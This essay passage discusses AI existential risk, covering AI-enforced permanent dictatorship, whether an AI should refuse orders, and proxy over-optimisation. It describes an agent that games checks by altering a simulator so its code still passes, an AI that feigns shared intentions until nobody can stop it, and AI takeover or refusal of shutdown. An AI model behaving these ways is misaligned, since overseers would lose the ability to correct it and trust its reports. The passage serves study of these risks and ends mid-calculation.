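Extermination is an existential catastrophe if nobody survives, but it may not be if the ruler spares a few favourites. If 5,000 people survived and their number doubled every 50 years, the population would return to eight billion in about a thousand years. As with the survivors of an AI's attack, however, recovery would be possible only if the attacker allowed it.

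### Would anyone order the death of everyone?

Very few people seem to want humanity to die out, and fewer still would kill to bring it about. No government has ever tried to exterminate the whole species. Genocidal rulers have wanted their own group to inherit their victims' land, and even most suicidal killers have had particular enemies. Exceptions include Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, which preached that an apocalypse was coming and hoped to bring it on. Nobody has reliable figures for how many people would destroy humanity if they could.

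Suppose that one person in a million (an invented figure) would exterminate humanity if they could. That would be 8,000 people worldwide. Nearly all of them lack the means today, and a head of state who shared their wish would need many helpers who didn't. A dominant AI that obeyed one person would remove the need for those helpers. If that person were chosen at random, the chance of picking one of the 8,000 would be only one in a million, so the AI's obedience wouldn't make extermination likely. The risk would depend entirely on who gives the orders and what that person might come to want.

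William MacAskill thinks likely global dictators are more prone than most people to sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy (*Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought, 2025). He worries that such a ruler might torture his enemies for entertainment. These traits do not imply a wish to kill everyone, and a narcissist may want people alive to admire him. But they make it more plausible that a ruler would kill everyone outside his own circle once he had no use for them.

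A ruler's wishes can also change. Hitler spent twelve years building up German industry, then ordered its destruction when he was losing the war. A person who ruled for centuries would have many chances to become paranoid, demented or desperate. If the AI carried out every order at once, people's survival would depend on how the ruler behaved at his worst. He could protect them by telling the AI in advance to ignore orders like Hitler's, but the AI would then sometimes disobey him.

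### Why have tyrannies ended so far?

The main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Caplan, quoting his chapter in *What the Future Holds*, points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, that China began to relax after Mao's death, and that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. He asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. He thinks totalitarianism would be one of the most important global risks if future totalitarians could learn to avoid the same mistakes.

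Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes are vulnerable at succession, because they last only if each generation of leaders believes in the regime as firmly as the last. While freer countries exist, a regime has to let its future leaders learn from them, or it will fall dangerously far behind. These leaders then see how other people live, and may lose their faith. Caplan concludes that the main technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession, and the main political danger is movement towards world government.

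If a regime controlled a singleton AI, no freer countries would remain for it to learn from or catch up with. The regime would also need no successor who believed in it if the AI enforced the founder's wishes after his death or kept him alive.

It might also preserve the worst kind of ruler. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty, risk-taking true believers, so the founders of revolutionary dictatorships are usually worse than their successors. He considers China amazingly lucky that a pragmatist, Deng Xiaoping, followed Mao. If the founding generation never died, the country would never get the chance of a better leader.

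### How could a regime last for ever?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case that a regime could use AI to preserve its goals long after its rulers die. Rulers now have to entrust their goals to human successors, who can misunderstand, disagree with or betray them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people, and its goals would exist as digital information. A regime could copy those goals exactly, store the copies in many places, and use AI that doesn't age or defect to enforce them.

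Digital information decays too, but copies can correct one another. Suppose that in any year each copy has a 1 per cent chance of getting a particular bit (a single 0 or 1) wrong. At the end of the year, the AI compares the copies and resets them all to whatever the majority contains. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them fail in the same year. The chance of this is

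3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

More copies quickly make errors even rarer.

| Number of copies | Yearly chance that the majority has a given bit wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | about 1 in 3 million |

If the AI's goals and everything else it had learned filled ten trillion bits, 29 copies would keep the chance of the majority getting even one bit wrong in a million years below one in a thousand. Real computers store data far more reliably than this example assumes, so they would need fewer copies.

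Voting reduces errors only if each copy is right more than half the time. If each copy were wrong more often than that, the majority would be wrong even more often than a single copy. *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, a blog post about mistakes in human and machine thinking, describes similar thresholds for computation. If each component's error rate is below the threshold, moderate extra work can push errors exponentially close to zero. According to the post, humans have some error correction, but in many areas not nearly enough to reach the threshold. This may be why a doctrine can change beyond recognition in a few generations even when everyone is trying to preserve it.

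The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. If an event that damages most copies together, such as a war or a sabotaged update, happens on average once in 10,000 years, the yearly risk cannot fall below 1 in 10,000, however many copies there are. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this kind of limit. They claim that a regime could become so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt it.

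An exact copy can also be hard to interpret. According to the blog post, it is difficult to say what counts as an error in anything as fuzzy as human thought. A founder might order the AI to protect "the nation". A thousand years later, the AI might have to decide whether the nation includes people who live on Mars or exist only as software, and checking the copy bit by bit against the original would not settle the question.

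Forethought's essay describes how rulers could deal with this. They would train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then give it control of the police and the armed forces, or have every police and military AI obey the same constitution. They would also store the original AGI, so that when later systems had learned new things and perhaps drifted, the regime could reload it and ask it to judge them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. The original might still give answers that its makers would have hated, but its answers would stay much the same over time.

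The ruler might not have to trust an AGI to carry out his wishes, because he could stay in office himself. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of it, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime might also design its citizens. Most new minds will probably be AIs, whose makers can choose their preferences, and parents or governments may one day choose children's preferences too. MacAskill therefore expects that people in such a dictatorship would mostly approve of it, and that the dictator would hardly need surveillance.

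None of these methods has to exist on the day of the coup. A government that can keep itself safe for ten years may use that time to find a way to stay safe for another twenty, and then for forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in the first period but halves that risk in each later one. It then has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent per period, the regime would eventually fall, but it would still have a 35 per cent chance of surviving the first ten periods, or more than 10,000 years.

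### What could still bring it down?

The ruling group could turn on itself. A junta's members may each want to rule alone, and an AI that obeys all of them would have to choose how to respond when their orders conflict. They might have the AI enforce a permanent agreement, but they would have to make it before one of them gained sole control. Ruling through many uploaded copies of one dictator would not necessarily prevent conflict, because each copy might think he should be in charge.

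An automated army also creates a new weakness. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a cyberattack can give the attacker control of such an army, whereas most forms of attack only destroy it. A single intruder might therefore overthrow a regime that no popular uprising could threaten. But the intruder would inherit an obedient army and population, so the tyranny might continue under a new ruler.

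Rulers sometimes give up power. Sulla, who had made himself dictator of Rome and killed many of his opponents, resigned voluntarily around 79 BC. Forethought concedes that a global dictator might do the same, or might think hard about his values and improve them. MacAskill doubts that this would happen often, because moral progress depends on open debate and a dictator can avoid hearing opposing views. A ruler might even use future technology to make his own beliefs unshakeable, as a zealot might do to prove his devotion. He would have to choose this while he still held those beliefs, but a single moment of such conviction in a thousand years would be enough to fix them permanently.

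Outside shocks have ended many regimes, but a singleton would have no foreign enemies, and MacAskill argues that advanced technology would let it predict or manage nearly all floods, droughts and diseases. New inventions would also stop destabilising it once there was little left to invent. The regime would therefore be most vulnerable in its early years, when technology was still changing quickly. A disaster large enough to destroy an established regime everywhere at once might leave few survivors to benefit from its fall.

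*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, for two reasons. Autonomous AI agents can cross borders, multiply and break the law, and secret police cannot frighten them into confessing. More citizens will also lose their jobs and stop being loyal to the state. The argument about AI agents assumes that the regime cannot align its AI, so it doesn't apply to a ruler whose AI obeys him. If the regime did lose control, the AI might gain the power that the people had hoped to recover. Disloyal, unemployed citizens would be a serious threat to a government that relied on human soldiers, but much less of a threat if it had robots.

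Such a regime would have to arise, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that these steps are unlikely. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, also rates permanent totalitarianism through AI as low in plausibility but moderate to high in severity, though the ratings rest on first impressions. In a 2008 post for Econlib, Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He wrote this long before AI could do the work of soldiers or officials.

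Caplan worried most that fear of other disasters would persuade countries to unite under one government. Martin describes a similar path in which governments introduce mass surveillance to stop people from misusing dangerous AI systems and then never remove it. The surveillance might be necessary at first, which would make it harder to oppose.

### Should an AI be able to refuse?

An AI that refused to help anyone seize power could restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials used to provide. But whatever lets it refuse a tyrant might also let it refuse the people trying to correct it.

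The case for obedience is that developers can repair mistakes in an AI's values only if it keeps accepting correction. An AI that decides for itself which orders are legitimate might conclude that its developers were plotting a coup when they were only fixing a fault. Even if it were right about a plot, resisting might make things worse, because people would then have good reason to fear every AI that had learned to overrule them.

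The case for letting the AI refuse orders is that its owners can be wrong or malicious, and perfect obedience would give them a power nobody has ever had. Developers who worry only about disobedient AI could end up helping a tyrant, a danger that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see in many alignment techniques.

One compromise is for the AI to refuse orders but never to resist. It could refuse to fire on a crowd, for example, but would not stop anybody from switching it off. This avoids the worst kind of disobedience, but a would-be dictator could retrain the AI until it agreed to fire. The protection would work only if he could not do this alone.

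Cotra proposes that AI should obey the law instead of its makers, which would stop a chief executive from using it for a private coup. The proposal would do less against a leader who could change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament, under heavy intimidation, passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws on its own, and many judges and officials treated the new laws as binding, as a law-abiding AI might have done. An AI could instead follow a constitution that nobody could change, but the people who wrote it would then be setting the rules for every later generation, including any they got wrong.

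It might be better to let the AI refuse orders, and to let people retrain it only with the approval of several independent bodies, such as a court, a legislature and an outside inspector. Developers could still correct a faulty AI, though more slowly, and a dictator would need accomplices again, though he could still bribe or threaten them. The bodies would also need real power over the AI before anybody used it to dominate the world, because a ruler who had an obedient dominant AI could replace their members.

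## How could a harmless goal lead a dominant AI to destroy civilisation?

A dominant AI could destroy civilisation while pursuing a goal that seemed harmless to the people who gave it, or a goal that training produced by accident. The destruction could be a means to the goal or a side effect of pursuing it.

In an early example that Bostrom gave in 2002, people tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. Bostrom says the designers mistakenly turned a subgoal into a supergoal. They wanted the answer because it would be useful to people, but they gave the AI no goal beyond finding it.

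Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, came up with a similar example, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on the field. He imagined an AI that takes over Earth's resources to build computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In the best-known version, which Bostrom published in 2003, a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips turns first Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

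In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An AI can evidently help to solve a very hard problem and then stop, without causing a catastrophe or using a solar system's worth of computers. But Alpöge, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), guided Claude's approach until near the end, and Claude did not control the world's resources. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what an AI would do if it had unlimited power and cared only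 about the proof. Such an AI might not stop even when it had one. If it wanted complete certainty, it could keep building computers to check the checking program for faults.

### Malignant failures

Most faulty machines just don't work, but in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a failure "malignant" if it involves an existential catastrophe. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on this part of the book, points out that people get no second try after such a failure, and that they must have succeeded at nearly everything else to build an AI competent enough to cause one. Bostrom described three kinds of malignant failure.

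In *perverse instantiation*, the AI achieves its goal in a way that its designers did not foresee and would hate. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. If the designers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it could put electrodes in the pleasure centres of everyone's brain. In an essay for IEET, a technology ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher explains that people overlook such methods because their habits of thought, which an AI may not share, filter them out.

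In *infrastructure profusion*, the AI turns a large part of the reachable universe into equipment for pursuing its goal. The Riemann and paperclip AIs are examples. An AI whose goal is to maximise its reward could do the same. After taking control of its reward signal and setting it to the maximum, it might use every available resource to keep it there.

*Mind crime* happens inside the AI's own computations. To learn about human psychology, for example, an AI might simulate people in great detail and then delete them. If the simulated people were conscious, this could be an enormous moral catastrophe. But a member of the reading group objected that mind crime doesn't fit Bostrom's definition of a malignant failure, because it doesn't stop real people from continuing their lives and could easily happen twice.

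An AI could take over the world without wanting to dominate anyone. The paperclip maximiser, for example, does so only because the world contains material for paperclips. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He is right that a clever machine need not have a desire to dominate, but the paperclip scenario doesn't depend on one.

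### Would a modest goal be safe?

Designers might ask for exactly one million paperclips instead of as many as possible. Bostrom replies that the AI could never be completely sure it had made a million, because its senses or memory might be wrong. Suppose that after one count there is a 1 in 100 chance that the number is wrong, and that each recount makes this chance a hundred times smaller. After *n* counts it is

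0.01ⁿ,

which is one in a million after three counts and one in a trillion after six, but never zero. If the AI cares about nothing else, another count is always worth making. It might build a vast computer to look for obscure ways in which it could have miscounted. The goal limits the number of paperclips but not the effort that goes into them.

One remedy is to penalise the AI for the resources it uses. If each count carries a penalty equivalent to a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the AI will stop after three, because a fourth would improve its chances by less than one in a million. But the penalties would need to cover every kind of loss that matters to people. If the designers penalised electricity use but forgot about land, the AI would have no reason to spare the land.

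Designers could also ask for a number within a range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million, but this doesn't help because the AI could never be certain that the number was in the range. Letting the AI stop once it was 95 per cent sure might help, but Bostrom answers that it might still reach that level in a way no human would choose. Building an ordinary factory would be enough, but so would taking over the world first and then building the factory.

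This reply shows that the goal permits a takeover, but not that the AI would have a reason to prefer one. The risk then depends on how the AI chooses among the plans that are good enough. The economist Herbert Simon observed that people usually take the first acceptable option they find, and an AI that did the same would probably think of the factory first. The researcher Jessica Taylor has proposed a more careful method, the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of the plans that a person might propose. The AI is then at most 100 times as likely as a person to choose any given plan. If people would propose a catastrophic plan once in a billion times, the AI would choose it at most once in ten million.

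A member of the reading group suggested telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. He argued that an AI too stupid to understand these conditions would be too stupid to understand "make ten paperclips". The instruction seems safe for an AI in an ordinary factory, but its meaning is less clear for an AI that already runs the world. If people depended on the AI for food and electricity, doing nothing would be a disaster. If it prevented any change to the usual course of the world, humanity would stagnate for good.

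A dominant AI would own the power stations, so it could keep optimising without anyone paying its electricity bill. Another member thought nobody would pay to run a machine that never stopped, and companies do have good reason to prefer AI that finishes a job and stops.

### What happens when a goal leaves something out?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this problem mathematically. It describes the world by listing things people value, such as health, beauty and free time. People want more of each, but all of them use some of the same limited resources. The designers give the AI a *proxy*, a simplified goal that includes only some of these things.

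They prove that if the AI settles in a state where the proxy is as high as possible, everything the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the AI could raise the proxy further by moving resources from something the proxy omits to something it includes. The AI would do this to raise the proxy, whether or not it disliked what it destroyed.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two goods. Let *x* be the amount of happiness in the world and *y* the amount of beauty, neither of which can fall below zero. People value both equally, so the true value of the world is *x* + *y*. Resources limit them to combinations where

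2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Happiness is easier to measure, so the designers tell the AI to maximise happiness alone. Starting from 3 units of each, it might take the following path.

| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Best possible world | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Happiness still rising | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Near the limit | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Happiness at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

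The world gets better at first, so early results would encourage the designers. At the end, the AI gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness. If the world could be hideous as well as plain, so that beauty could fall to −10, the AI would gain another 0.07 units of happiness and the true value would drop to about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit if something the proxy leaves out can get bad enough.

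A nearly right goal can therefore still lead to the loss of almost everything of value. Danaher quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with a phone number, where dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted. Yudkowsky also imagines aliens with nearly all our values but much less capacity for boredom, who might spend most of their computing power replaying a single perfect experience.

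Even a goal that included everything that matters could lead to disaster if the AI gave some of it the wrong weight. In Neth's example, an AI that valued beauty one-twentieth as much as happiness would still reduce beauty to zero. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment (2026)* describes a restaurant whose AI values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The paper proves that such catastrophic goals can exist even when developers have strong guarantees of alignment, but it does not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

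Designers could also reward a means as if it were an end, which is close to Bostrom's diagnosis of the mathematical machine. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends (2025)* analyses an agent that gets a large reward for reaching its real goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designers also attach a small reward to a step along the way, the agent may earn more by staying at that step for ever. For example, if the real goal is worth 1,000 points but the agent can reach it only once in 100,000 moves, pursuing it earns an average of 0.01 points per move. Staying at a step worth 0.05 points per move earns five times as much.

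### How much would designers have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this danger comes from the AI's competence. A robot running an untrained neural network falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot given a random goal may rearrange the whole world to suit that goal.

They also describe a superintelligent coding agent that manages a power grid. Its goal is to reduce outages and pass regular safety simulations. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading exceeds a limit, so the agent raises the limit. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This makes outages less frequent but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Engineers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they could not list every other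 trick in advance.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a safe goal must contain at least

*K* / *a*

bits of information about what the designers want. Here *a* is the chance that a highly capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the situations it might face, for whichever outcome is easiest to achieve. *K* measures how far the safe level of performance is above what an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve. The designers need so much information because the first good outcome they describe may turn out to be impossible, so they have to supply roughly 1/*a* alternatives.

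If *K* is 4 and *a* is one in a million, the minimum is 4 million bits, less than many photographs. If *a* is one in a quadrillion, the minimum is 500 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitively large, because each outcome is an entire future history and almost none of these histories is achievable. The theorem assumes, though, that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes and argue that grouping would not reduce the requirement much. But people learn a great deal from a few examples, and an AI that learned in a similar way might need far less information than the theorem implies.

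### When would a proxy do no harm?

The theorems about proxies also depend on assumptions that are often false in ordinary life. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every good competes with the others for resources. But some things that a goal leaves out may help to achieve it. An owner who cares only about a factory's output still has to keep the workers healthy enough to work. A dominant AI with enough machines would not have this reason to look after people.

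The outcome also depends on how bad the world is to begin with. In Neth's example, if the world starts with only 2 units each of happiness and beauty, its true value rises from 4 to 4.25 even though all the beauty disappears. Neth therefore thinks Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is too weak to guarantee that things get worse. He also thinks it is too strong, because it excludes any theory that limits how bad the world can be, and a proxy could clearly do harm even with such a limit.

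He proposes a simpler condition. Suppose the proxy goal leaves out something the world now has, such as breathable air, and losing it completely would make the world worse than it is today, whatever else improved. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave us worse off. This version does not require the loss to be unlimited, and the result is an existential catastrophe if what people lose is their lives.

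Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to avoid the harm. An AI could pursue its proxy while keeping everything else constant, though it would have to know what everything else was. Or people could keep giving it new goals as circumstances changed. In their model, the second approach reliably improves the world if the AI doesn't waste resources and people choose each new goal well. The AI must also change things slowly enough for people to react, and let them change its goal.

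Neth objects that people would have to know how much each thing mattered at every stage, even though they were using a proxy only because they couldn't measure this. He prefers the less ambitious rule of stopping the AI whenever the world seems to be getting worse. This rule might fail if the harm appeared only after a delay, and it would certainly fail if the AI would not let anyone stop it.

### The night a reward changed sign

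In 2019, OpenAI researchers accidentally trained GPT-2, a predecessor of today's chatbots, to produce the worst text it could. The model learned from a reward based on human ratings and a penalty for straying too far from ordinary language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences (2019)* reports that a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded for writing what people liked least.

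Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. The researchers had told the people who rated its text to give very low marks to sexually explicit passages. With the reward reversed, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening it had to continue. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggested that the raters should have had something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

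*Superintelligence 12* uses a satnav to help explain why this bug was so unusual. Most bugs are like connecting the wires inside the satnav wrongly, which will probably stop it working at all. The reversed reward was like typing in the wrong address, which makes the satnav guide you expertly to the wrong place.

The same project also had a less dramatic failure that involved no bug. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers asked raters to make sure that summaries were accurate, and the raters preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the original, so the model learned to copy. On one set of news articles, 98 per cent of the sentences it produced were copies, and raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people 84 per cent of the time. Its ratings had gone up, but it was not writing the kind of summary the researchers wanted.

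Bad data can have an effect like that of a reversed sign. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides (2026)* describes an experiment on a leading *reward model*, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. After training on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as the better one, the reward model reversed its preferences in that subject and in seven others. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model that the reward model was built from.

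### Could a near miss be worse than a random goal?

An AI with a random goal, such as making paperclips, would have no reason to keep people alive once it had no use for them. An AI with an almost correct goal might keep them alive in terrible conditions. Yudkowsky (2017) calls this a *hyperexistential risk*, the risk of a fate worse than everyone dying quickly and paperclips filling the universe. If an AI contained an exact description of everything people value, a single wrong sign could make it pursue the opposite. An AI that knew nothing about human values would be much less likely to do this by accident, so Yudkowsky wants designers to stay well away from any design close to such an outcome.

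An AI's goal could be slightly wrong rather than reversed. For example, an AI that valued human life but not happiness might keep as many people alive as possible, for as long as possible, however much they suffered. The researcher Brian Tomasik warns on his website Reducing Suffering that slightly wrong alignment could cause astronomical amounts of suffering. He argues that in some of these cases, promoting your values more successfully could make the future worse by your own standards.

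It doesn't follow that developers should give up on alignment. In an invented example, a careless project has a 50 per cent chance of a good future and a 50 per cent chance of extinction. A careful one has an 89 per cent chance of a good future, a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of permanent torment. If extinction counts as zero, the careful project is better unless the torment is more than 39 times as bad as the good future is good. Some people who give special weight to suffering would say it is that bad.

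Reversed goals should also be relatively easy to detect. Anyone reading GPT-2's output at the time would have known at once that something was wrong. Over years of development and use, people should notice if a dominant AI preferred the worst answer to every question, unless it was clever enough to hide this or the reversal happened late. Subtler near misses are more worrying, because an AI that valued life but not happiness might behave well as long as most of the people in its care were reasonably happy.

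### Wouldn't a superintelligence know what we meant?

Bostrom accepts that any superintelligence would know that people who ask for more smiles do not want to be paralysed, but he distinguishes knowing what people meant from caring about it. A tax lawyer may understand what parliament intended and still use a loophole. Bostrom argues that an AI whose final goal is to make people smile will care about its designers' intentions only as a means to that goal. It might study those intentions closely so that it could pretend to share them until nobody could stop it.

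This argument assumes that designers fix the AI's goal before the AI understands what they mean. Danaher mentions critics such as Richard Loosemore, who object that developers do not have to build AI this way, and the way language models are built largely supports their objection. A language model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, which teaches it how people use words and what they usually want. Developers then train it to give helpful answers to requests. If you ask one to make you smile, it will probably tell you a joke. It interprets your request using everything else it has learned, and does not adopt the request as its final goal. It is now hard to believe that a dominant AI descended from such models would kill everyone just because someone worded a request badly.

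Human writing also contains much of the information that Marklund and colleagues say a safe goal would need. It includes many examples of what people praise, regret and fear, although most of it is not about what people value.

Over-optimisation is still a danger, but it now comes more from training than from the wording of requests. Developers reward models for things they can measure, such as high ratings or code that passes its tests. Neth notes that language models have learned to flatter and deceive people because users like it, and that they exploit loopholes in programming tasks. Even if a model understood that engineers want a reliable power grid, training that rewarded it for fewer outages could teach it to raise the safety limits.

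It is unclear how far the theorems apply to such models, because they concern an agent that pursues a fixed goal as far as it can, whereas developers usually stop training early or keep the model close to its original behaviour. Marklund and colleagues show that such limits can make an imperfect goal useful instead of catastrophic. They also acknowledge that a trained model is not explicitly maximising anything, and they leave the question of when such a model is safe to future research.

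Human writing gives less guidance about what people mean to an AI that has unlimited power. The instruction "make everyone happy" is fairly clear as long as nobody can redesign everyone's brain. A dominant AI might be able to do that, and other things that hardly any of the people who wrote its training text had considered. Some people would welcome permanent artificial bliss, and others would think it little better than death. An AI that cared about what people meant would have to ask them before it acted and let them refuse.

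## Could a dominant AI with good goals destroy civilisation by accident?

A dominant AI might understand what people want, care about it, and still ruin civilisation by mistake. It could be wrong about the facts or about what is good for people. It could change for the worse while trying to improve itself, or break down after everyone had come to depend on it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that "accidental" here means only that nobody intended the harm. The actions may be deliberate, and every part of the system may work as designed.

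### Effects that nobody foresaw

Around 1930, American chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons to replace the poisonous gases in refrigerators. These gases did not burn and were not poisonous. Factories had made them for over forty years when two chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the layer is now slowly recovering.

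A dominant AI could make a similar mistake much faster. It might put a new material into every home within a year, while the harm would still take decades to appear. Simulations would help only if the AI already knew enough to include the harmful effect. Luuk uses Archimedes to illustrate that even exceptional intelligence cannot make up for missing knowledge. The AI could try the material in one town and wait, which would be enough for many technologies. A local trial would not help with a gas that spreads round the planet, or with an experiment that could destroy the planet at the first attempt.

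Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, as the first existential risk that people created, because there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but he argues that it was still a risk at the time, since people can only base decisions on what they know when they make them.

Particle colliders later raised similar fears. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might tip it into a more stable one, destroying everything within a bubble that expands at the speed of light. A collision might also produce a small black hole, or a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Current physics suggests that none of this will happen. The Moon has also survived billions of years of cosmic ray strikes, often with more energy than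 any collider can produce.

The second argument is more reassuring because it doesn't require a complete theory of physics, but it covers only experiments that resemble something in nature. A dominant AI with a whole planet's resources might create conditions that have never occurred anywhere.

### How far can an AI trust a proof of safety?

Suppose an AI calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the risk only if the argument behind the number is sound. The full risk is

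(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

If the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be one in 1,000, the total is

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The true figure is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the AI's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

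One in 1,000 is a fairly generous assumption for human science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also apply the reasoning to their own argument, and conclude that even someone who thinks they are 90 per cent likely to be wrong should raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

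A superintelligence would make some kinds of mistake far less often than others. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A superintelligence would rarely make such a slip, and a computer can check every step of a proof, but checking the steps can't show that the proof describes the real world. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant physics but left an important reaction out of their model. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that left out radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered.

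Safety arguments for colliders have contained errors too. One such argument put the risk of producing a dangerous strangelet at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider below two in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the argument had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. Correcting the mistake lowered the estimated risk to less than one in a trillion a year.

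Several independent arguments are much safer than one. The assessment of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that they would evaporate, that if they didn't, they could not lose their electric charge as a dangerous one would have to, and that if both claims were wrong, dense stars would already have been destroyed. If three arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a paper on how courts should treat such dangers, reports that one of the physicists behind the assessment spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but argues that a number so low is uninformative because the estimate is much more likely to be wrong. A single AI may also overlook the same problem in all its arguments, in which case a fourth or fifth adds little.

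### Mistakes in philosophy

A philosophical mistake may never come to light, whereas a failed experiment usually reveals that something was wrong. Suppose a dominant AI concludes that a computer copy of a person's brain would be conscious, and offers everyone a long and happy life as a copy. Everybody accepts, and their bodies die. If the AI was wrong, nobody is left to experience anything, though the copies keep reporting that they are happy. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* lists the replacement of people by unconscious copies as one way a benevolent AI could fail. Asking for consent would not prevent this, because the people who consented would be making the same mistake as the AI.

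An AI could also go wrong in its treatment of tiny probabilities. In a thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow. If you judge each choice by multiplying the value of its outcomes by their probabilities, he can always promise enough to make you hand it over. Now suppose an AI that reasons this way sees a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that sacrificing all eight billion people today would save 10³⁰ lives later. The expected gain is

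10³⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10¹⁰,

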